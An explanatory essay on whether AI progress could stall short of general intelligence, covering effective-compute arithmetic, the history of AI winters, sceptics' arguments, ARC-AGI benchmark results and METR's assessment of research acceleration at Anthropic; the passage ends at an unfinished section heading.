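# Could AI development stall short of general intelligence, and what would that change for safety work?

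## What would count as a stall in AI development?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled human can. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are trying to build one, and most planning for the risks of AI assumes that someone will succeed soon. A stall is a period of ten years or more in which AI stays short of AGI, either because progress has slowed sharply or stopped, or because AI has much further to go than people expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists some possible causes (a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation) but does not develop the scenario.

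Whether AI has stalled depends on how general intelligence is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect require a system that forms and pursues its own goals, or one that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI could therefore reach the first target without stalling and still appear stalled for decades to someone judging it by the second.

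Part of that gap comes from mixing up three events: a laboratory builds a system with some ability, firms start using it, and the economy visibly changes. American factories took two to four decades to get productivity gains out of electricity. A stall concerns only the first event. If AGI existed and companies were slow to use it, growth statistics might look the same as in a stall, but the risks that worry safety researchers would already be present.

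### Milestones short of AGI

Forecasters who build quantitative models often forecast something narrower than AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the most detailed, covers a series of milestones, beginning with the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of AI research and development without people. It must match the best human researcher in what the modellers call research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A later milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a slightly higher bar than AGI, which requires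 only the level of a skilled human.

Forecasters use the narrower targets partly because they can tie them to something measurable. The AI Futures Project first used the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, points out that a single parameter in the model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Lifland and colleagues have since added other measures, and they prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guess is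 that a factor of 20 would mark the automated coder.

The other reason is that the speed of progress might change at these milestones, since an AI that does AI research could help build its successor. Reaching one milestone doesn't guarantee reaching the next. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's model, the acceleration fades until more compute becomes available, so a stall could in principle begin after the automated coder milestone.

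### Four things that people call a stall

"Stall" can describe at least four situations. In a plateau, new systems are no more capable than old ones. In a slowdown, systems keep improving, but by less each year. In the third situation, progress is steady but AGI is still far off. The fourth is an imposed halt, in which a war, a law or an agreement among companies stops the work, even if the technology could have advanced further.

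People most often miss the long-distance case, in which AI advances quickly but still has far to go. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, compares this to a fast speedboat crossing the very wide Pacific. At the time, critics were saying that AI had hit a plateau, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was extrapolating to AGI by 2026 or 2027. The essay argued that both sides were looking only at speed. Its examples of things AI could not do are now dated, and it doesn't measure the remaining distance, but its logic still holds. Evidence that AI is improving quickly, which is what most measurements in 2026 show, counts against a plateau and against slower growth. It is much less informative about how far there is to go, and it doesn't show whether a government will step in. Forecasts often exclude government intervention by assumption. Lifland and colleagues,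 for example, state that theirs assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

### Inputs and effective compute

Comparing these cases requires some account of what drives progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run a system. Algorithms are the methods. Data is the text, images and artificially generated material the system learns from. Researchers are a fourth input, since people (increasingly with AI's help) have to find better methods and run the experiments that test them.

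Forecasters usually fold compute and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, because developers now need less compute to reach any given level. The size of that shift is the compute efficiency gain, and

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute.

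If a new method needs only a third of the compute to get the same result, a training run of 10²⁶ operations achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ with the old method, so its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶. Another measure of algorithmic progress is how much capability rises when compute is held fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways.

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The rate of algorithmic progress is less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which range from roughly 3x to 4x a year. Their agreement is a bit less reassuring than it looks, because the rate depends on what one counts. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers how fast the compute needed to repeat another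 developer's result falls. According to its discussion, the method overestimates the rate, but 3x is still too low.

Compute and algorithms are not independent inputs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured efficiency gains may result from growth in compute and reflect fewer new discoveries than the totals suggest. If so, a chip shortage would also slow algorithmic progress. The formula also omits data. The AI Futures Project's model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland, one of its builders, guesses that modelling data properly would push the forecasts slightly later.

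### Distance and speed

With a unit in hand, the whole question fits in one line:

time to AGI = remaining distance ÷ speed.

The distance is the number of further factors of ten of effective compute that AGI requires, and the speed is the number of factors of ten that developers add each year. As an illustration, if compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 13.5x a year, which is a speed of about 1.13 factors of ten a year. Suppose the speed falls to 0.4 after four years because chips, power or money have run short. Algorithmic growth of 3x a year would give a speed of 0.48 even if compute stopped growing entirely, so a speed of 0.4 means that algorithmic progress has slowed somewhat too. By then developers have covered about 4.5 factors of ten, and they must cover the rest at the lower speed.

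| Distance to AGI (factors of ten) | Years if speed stays at 1.13 | Years if speed falls to 0.4 after year four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 22.7 |

At a distance of 3, the slowdown makes no difference because AGI arrives before it begins. At a distance of 12, it adds about twelve years. Limits on inputs therefore matter only if AGI is hard. A forecaster who is confident that AGI is close can ignore chip supply, while one who predicts a long stall because the chips will run out is also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that AGI requires far more than the chips already on order can deliver. Difficulty alone can cause a stall, since a distance of 12 takes more than ten years even without a slowdown. Scarce inputs cannot cause one unless AGI is also hard, so the two arguments should not be added up as though each could stand alone.

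The lesson holds for limits that take effect after some years, but not for an abrupt halt. If a war or a treaty stopped all progress after one year, developers would have covered only 1.13 factors of ten, and they could not cover even the distance of 3 until work resumed.

Uncertainty about the present speed of progress matters much less than uncertainty about the distance to AGI, which nobody can measure. If compute grows 4x to 6x a year and algorithms improve 3x to 4x a year, a distance of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 9 to 11 years at constant speed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the distance from the compute it would take to train something like a human brain. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates from AI's results on benchmarks. Both approaches assume that more effective compute would eventually produce AGI. If AGI needs an idea that scaling will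 not supply, the model can represent that only crudely, as a very large distance that a discovery might suddenly shorten.

### The two AI winters

AI has disappointed its backers before, and people in the field call the periods that followed "AI winters". There were two, by the usual account.

The first stall followed large promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation. By 1966 an official American review had found so little to show for machine translation that US funding for it dried up. In Britain the Science Research Council asked an outsider, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, to survey the field. His *Lighthill Report* (1973) found that no part of it had produced the impact its workers had promised. He singled out one general cause, the "combinatorial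 explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows far faster, so methods that work on a table-top of coloured blocks fail on anything larger. British funders lost confidence for almost a decade, until the Alvey programme of the 1980s.

In the United States the damage was patchier. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use, and DARPA, the department's research agency and the main funder of AI, later moved money out of robotics. Yet funding for the three leading university laboratories hardly fell in the years around the amendment. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh shows that membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978,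 which would be unlikely if the field were collapsing. The mid-1970s winter looks like a real British funding crisis that later accounts wrongly extended to other countries.

The late 1980s were worse. This time the promise was expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, their chief promoter, argued that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional. In 1983 DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to a Strategic Computing programme whose goals included a self-driving land vehicle. Federal spending on AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

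Haigh's later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, describes how the boom ended. The most famous expert system configured computers for the manufacturer DEC. It and a related system reportedly saved the company over $40 million a year, but by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other firms could afford anything similar. Ordinary workstations undercut the expensive machines that start-ups had built for AI programs, and that industry collapsed. DARPA gave up on the autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards high-performance numerical computing. Haigh calls what followed a two-decade slump, which ended in the 2010s with deep learning. Deep learning descends from research that the AI mainstream had written off and that was pursued under names such as pattern recognition.

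Both AI winters began with a gross underestimate of the distance left to cover, and cuts in money and staff then slowed progress. Funding and reputation fell more than ability did. Speech recognition kept improving during the second winter, and AI techniques spread quietly inside other software. Haigh traces the field's early weakness to its dependence on a few laboratories, costly computers and a handful of government sponsors, and above all to its lack of products that anyone would buy. Companies now sell such products, and the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing roughly fourfold a year. A single agency could no longer cause a winter by withdrawing its funding, though investors might.

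## Why might general AI be much harder to build than trends suggest?

Nobody can measure how far away AGI is, so people who think it is far off usually point to an ability that current systems lack. Most argue that AGI needs this ability, that the methods companies use today will not produce it however much compute they add, and that nobody is likely to find a method that will for a long time. If all three claims are true, AGI is far off even if AI is progressing rapidly in other areas.

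Many researchers doubt that today's methods will be enough. For a 2025 report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question was about a method, not a date, although people often cite the result as a forecast that AGI is far away. Someone who expected one more invention in 2026 and AGI in 2027 could give the same answer as someone who expected AGI in 2200. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Companies had only recently begun to train models by rewarding correct answers to checkable problems, and respondents may have disagreed about whether that was more scaling or something new.

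The harder thing to establish is that the missing pieces will take decades to find, and on that point the sceptics' record is worse.

### Models of the world and learning on the job

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn first by predicting text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks they are the wrong approach, so he left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says AI still needs models of the world learned from the senses, an intuitive grasp of physics, consistent memory, planning and reasoning.

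LeCun argues, roughly, that to plan, a system must predict what the world will be like after each action it might take. He thinks it can learn to do that only from video, sound and other sensor data, because text leaves out most of the physical world. Language models learn mainly from text, so he concludes that scaling them will not produce a system that can plan. Brown University (2026), reporting on a lecture he gave there in April, summarised his view of the approach as "essentially a dead end". His evidence is mostly about what machines still cannot do in the physical world. At a conference in the summer of 2026, he pointed out that we still have no domestic robots and no "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

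LeCun's evidence is accurate. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but only within chosen areas, and no robot does the housework. This bears less on AGI than he suggests, though, because AGI requires only *intellectual* work, which a system could do without being able to load a dishwasher.

His list also includes reasoning and planning, where his prediction has failed, at least for mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Twelve days after the release, Anthropic posted a five-page paper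 that settles the invariant subspace problem. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (loosely, every well-behaved infinite matrix) maps some non-trivial closed subspace into itself. The answer is no, because an internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not.

In late 2025, Fortune reported LeCun's argument that language models, including those Claude descends from, merely predict text and do not understand the world. They may not understand it in his sense, but their trouble with sensor data turned out to be a poor reason to expect them to struggle with abstract reasoning.

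Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model imitates what people say and has no goal in the world, so it has no standard for whether an action turned out well. It also stops learning when its training ends, unlike an animal, which learns from the consequences of its actions all its life. Sutton concluded that AI which learns continually from experience will need a different design, which will displace language models.

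He is still right that ordinary use does not change most of these systems' weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine a model's behaviour. But engineers have found that letting a model take notes can partly substitute for changing its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open Chinese model, that plays unfamiliar computer games. It tries a short batch of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out and which scripts are worth reusing. It never trains its weights on the games it is playing. It scored 75.56% on a test that every frontier model had failed nine months earlier.

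On a task that lasts a few hours, an AI system can use notes to do much of what Sutton thought would require learning. But experienced employees know a good deal that nobody has managed to write down, so notes may not replace several years in a job, and that part of Sutton's argument still stands.

### Chollet's tests of learning from few examples

François Chollet opened his views to refutation by co-founding ARC Prize, which publishes tests of general intelligence and runs contests on them. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, a system that has memorised the solutions to many problems may score well on exams without being very intelligent. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his complaint that the rush to larger models blurred the distinction between memorisation and intelligence.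 Chollet (2025) concludes in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He has also said that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

François Chollet's ARC tests use puzzles that are easy for people and that no model can have memorised. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few coloured grids, each with a transformed version, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

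ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, was supposed to be much harder for AI. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

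The scores depend on how efficiently a player learns, not only on whether the player eventually wins. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need far more exploration than a person. It now says this was wrong for frontier models.

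But the scores depend heavily on the "harness", the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. An alternative uses features built by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress a long history.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
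| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Part of what looked like missing intelligence on ARC-AGI-3 was missing memory, which took months rather than decades to fix. A person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also play badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was failing at simple puzzle games even though it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. Letting the model keep its reasoning and compress its history tripled its score. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with Claude models that were already available in July, using a harness that made the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. A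 sceptic could still take the gap between these scores and those under the standard conditions as a sign that engineers have to add memory separately, and ARC Prize does think a future AGI should pass under the standard conditions.

Chollet was partly right, because larger pretraining alone did not beat his tests. The winning systems also reason at length, test their guesses and revise them. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, which suggests that size is not the main factor. But people were wrong to infer from his tests that AI which could not solve such simple puzzles must be a long way from general intelligence.

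ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Those caveats are fair, but in the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as demands that the test shares with real-world tasks. If failing the test was evidence that AGI was distant, passing it must be some evidence that AGI is closer.

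### Moravec's paradox and the cost of human-like work

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement but very little time to improve abstract reasoning, which feels hard to us because we are bad at it.

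Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that computers' advantage over people shrinks as tasks become more like those evolution shaped us for. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they are about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. The work not yet automated is even closer to our strengths, so Erdil expects that AI will at first need at least as much compute as the brains it replaces. Partly for this reason, his median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it roughly a 30% chance of happening within ten.

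Erdil estimates when AI work might overtake human work by assuming that a machine needs about as much computation as a person to do the same work. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, all human brains together perform roughly 10²⁵. Erdil projects that in 20 years a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ a second, ten times the human total. He takes this as a natural point for AI to overtake humans. The estimate depends on the assumption that machines and people need similar amounts of computation, and on the figure for the brain, which is very uncertain.

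Erdil reaches a similar answer from revenue. He estimates that the world's wages for remote work total about $20 trillion a year. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate. But fast-growing industries usually slow down, and Erdil prefers a projection in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes one year, seven doublings take 26 years at this declining rate, compared with seven years at a constant rate.

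The Riemann proof does not count for much against Erdil, since Moravec's paradox implies that machines will prove theorems before they can cook. ARC-AGI-3 counts for more, because its games are easy for untrained people. Even there, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for about 1,470 human attempts at the roughly $12.78 per game that ARC Prize paid people. Then in December Frieder's system scored 75.56% in nine hours on a single graphics card. That score was lower than Astra's and came from a different set of games, but it suggests that a large cost disadvantage can shrink within months. Erdil's ten-year forecast runs until 2035, and nothing that has happened so far could refute its 30% probability.

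### Obstacles that nobody can see yet

Steve Newman, who wrote the speedboat essay in Second Thoughts, thinks general AI is a long way off, partly because of how people test AI. We mostly test it on tasks that have a clear right answer and need little background, such as passing the bar exam, rather than on work like practising law. These are also the easiest tasks to train AI on. They are a biased sample of human work, so high scores on them are poor evidence of how well AI would do the rest. Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming. It looks close to being a general athlete, but it has never faced an opponent or played with a team-mate.

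Newman listed tasks that AI was not yet "eligible" to attempt, including troubleshooting an underperforming team, writing a tightly plotted novel and managing a room of third-graders. One of his readers objected that several of these need access more than intelligence. An AI given the team's emails and chat history might diagnose the trouble quite well. The objection seems right about the team but less so about the novel.

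The general form of Newman's claim can't be tested, because however many obstacles AI clears, there could always be another that only becomes visible later. His best example of a breakthrough that scaling could not produce is o1, the OpenAI model that learned to sustain a chain of reasoning through a new kind of training. But o1 appeared about a year and a half after GPT-4, which weakens the case that AGI is far off. If AGI needs three or four more inventions of that size, and they come at that rate, the delay is several years. A stall would require far more inventions, or ones that are much harder to find, and the only reason Newman offers for expecting either is the bias in the tests.

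### Missing ideas, and evolution as a guide

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI will come from combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent and search. A few unusually deep thinkers produce such ideas, often in sequence, because each depends on the last. Companies have increased their compute far faster than their number of such thinkers, and adding people does little to speed up work that must be done in order. He guessed that AGI had a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years, with a median date of about 2075.

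A common reply is that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, who both study AI timelines, have argued that with enough compute developers could run a comparable search themselves, so ideas are not strictly necessary. Benson-Tilsen agrees in principle but expects that anyone who tried it would see very little happen, because designing a simulated world in which intelligence can evolve is itself a deep problem. Shortcuts that reduce the computation enough to make the search feasible may also rule out the paths by which human intelligence evolved. Evolution also needs many successive generations, which cannot be run in parallel on extra chips. Nobody has run such a search at close to the required scale, so this part of the dispute is untested. The question matters less than it did because AI has advanced by other means.

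Benson-Tilsen's remarks about language models are easier to check. When a person talks fluently about an area of mathematics, we infer that they can recognise its structures in new settings. He warned that this inference fails for language models, because their developers optimise them for tasks that are short and easy to score and that have many examples. He also expected models to reach the limit of their ability to use new analogies well before people do. The Riemann proof was not short, and Claude had no earlier proof to copy. So at least in mathematics, a model can succeed at a task that doesn't meet two of his three conditions, though this one was still easy to score.

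He could answer that Alpöge supplied much of the approach, so the significant ideas may have been human. That defence is weaker for the invariant subspace problem, because Anthropic says that the model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it. He is still right, more generally, that being unable to name an obstacle to general AI doesn't show there is none, and that a system with *some* form of memory or planning may lack the full human kind. But 3% to 10% now looks too low as an estimate for the years up to the mid-2030s, since it rested largely on limits that AI has passed.

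### Proofs that human-like learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made the most ambitious claim, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and draw as many clean samples of human behaviour as time allows. The engineer must find a program, below a given length, that behaves as a human might noticeably more often than chance would. They prove that if some method could always do this in a feasible amount of time, it could also be used to solve every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no feasible method can do that. They conclude that building human-like AI by learning from human data is intractable, meaning the time required grows so fast that no realistic amount of compute would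 suffice.

The proof depends on the word "always". The theorem rules out a method that succeeds on every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns as well hidden as a message in a good cipher. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, full of regularities, and may not be among the hard cases. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in 2024, and it seems decisive. Many scheduling problems are also intractable in the worst case, yet airlines still produce timetables. Language models already predict human text far better than chance, which should be infeasible if human behaviour were among the hard cases.

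The assumptions also leave out any route to AGI that does not imitate people, such as training a model by rewarding correct proofs instead of matching what a human would write. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become larger, so no single working system could contradict it. Even if the mathematics is sound, the theorem is not a testable prediction about AI and gives no reason to expect a stall.

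### Does success on checkable problems carry over to messy work?

After 2026, the sceptics' best remaining argument is that AI's great successes have come on tasks where a computer can check the results. For example, a computer can check a proof in Lean automatically and without error, so developers can let a model try millions of times and reward each success. The results of a marketing campaign take months to arrive, and even then people disagree about what worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls the ARC-AGI result impressive but predicts "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks.

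People who expect AGI fairly soon also take seriously the difference between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs little originality. It puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. If skill at checkable tasks carried over completely to other work, these two forecasts would be very hard to reconcile.

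Skill at proving theorems has transferred poorly before. In 1956 a program that Herbert Simon helped to write could prove theorems in logic, but this didn't help predict when machines would be able to run an office. That program could do nothing else, though, whereas the models of 2026 write software, play unfamiliar games and do mathematics, so whatever they have learned is at least somewhat general. Finding a proof is also messier than checking one in Lean, which can't show a mathematician which of a hundred half-formed approaches deserves the next month. Someone has to make a plan, notice that it is failing and drop it, and those habits should be useful in many jobs. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers similarly think the Riemann proof and the ARC-AGI-3 results drew on the same abilities to find goals, plan, remember and explore.

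The organisers also say that frontier AI can now work exhaustively through open problems *once someone has formalised them*. Their next test, ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is about inventing new ideas. If much skilled work is hard to turn into problems with checkable answers, AI could keep astonishing mathematicians for years and still fall short of AGI. At the end of 2024 Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks, and as of September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them. Measurements of AI on real paid work, where a client has to accept the result, test more directly whether success on formalised problems carries over to such work.

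## Is AI progress slowing down or speeding up?

The Remote Labor Index comes close to such a test. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

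Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a plateau, but they probably overstate how much the agents' underlying ability changed, because a project passes or fails as a whole. Suppose each project has six independent parts, all of which must be good enough. An agent that gets each part right 54% of the time passes 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each part right 86% of the time passes about 40%. Freelance projects also suit AI because they come with a brief and end in something a judge can look at. Still, no program can check a design the way Lean checks a proof, so the rise is some evidence that success on automatically checkable problems carries over to other work.

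The index is barely a year old, so it can't show whether progress has sped up. Measuring a change in pace requires a longer series of scores, and several such series appeared within three weeks in November 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and took no payment.

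The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR could date unreleased models by when most employees got access to them. It then compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in a single year.

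That interval understates the uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's team did not all agree on the figure of two, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

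The data could also reflect a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was far ahead of earlier models. An early analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested that Anthropic might have used more compute than its trend implied, in which case later models would fall back to a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in slope. The unreleased models in METR's data make that reading much harder to defend, because they continue along the steeper line.

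AI progress can jump and also follow a steeper trend afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change begins ten weeks later. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one. The chart has too few models to show whether that guess is right, but progress speeds up in all these fits.

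METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% estimate is the least certain number in the assessment. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but that doesn't make Anthropic's models improve 12 times faster. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and it may show nothing useful.

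Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid revealing anything that might speed up its competitors. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's judgment where it goes beyond the benchmark scores. One reason to give that judgment some weight is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

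The same visit suggested that public statements can lag behind progress inside a company. Anthropic had said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

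### Is Anthropic only catching up with OpenAI?

The best objection to METR's account came from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). ECI scores for the best models from any company also began rising roughly twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models such as o1, and the rate then stayed constant. But nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Scores for Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled.

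So each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents were too weak then. nostalgebraist asks why we should credit them with the later one, when Anthropic might simply have got the gains from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

One of METR's own results fits this explanation. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If nostalgebraist is right, another reason is that OpenAI made its jump during METR's baseline period, which made the industry's baseline faster and its later speedup look smaller.

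The growth rate of a total can also rise when none of its parts is growing any faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports this pattern in the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

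If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, AI contributed less to the speedup than METR thinks, and there is less reason to expect another one. (Whether faster research leads to still faster research is a separate question.) But the objection does little to support predictions of a stall. OpenAI's slope did not fall back after its break, Anthropic's hasn't so far, and even a one-time speedup brings AGI sooner if it lasts.

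### OpenAI's pretraining loss

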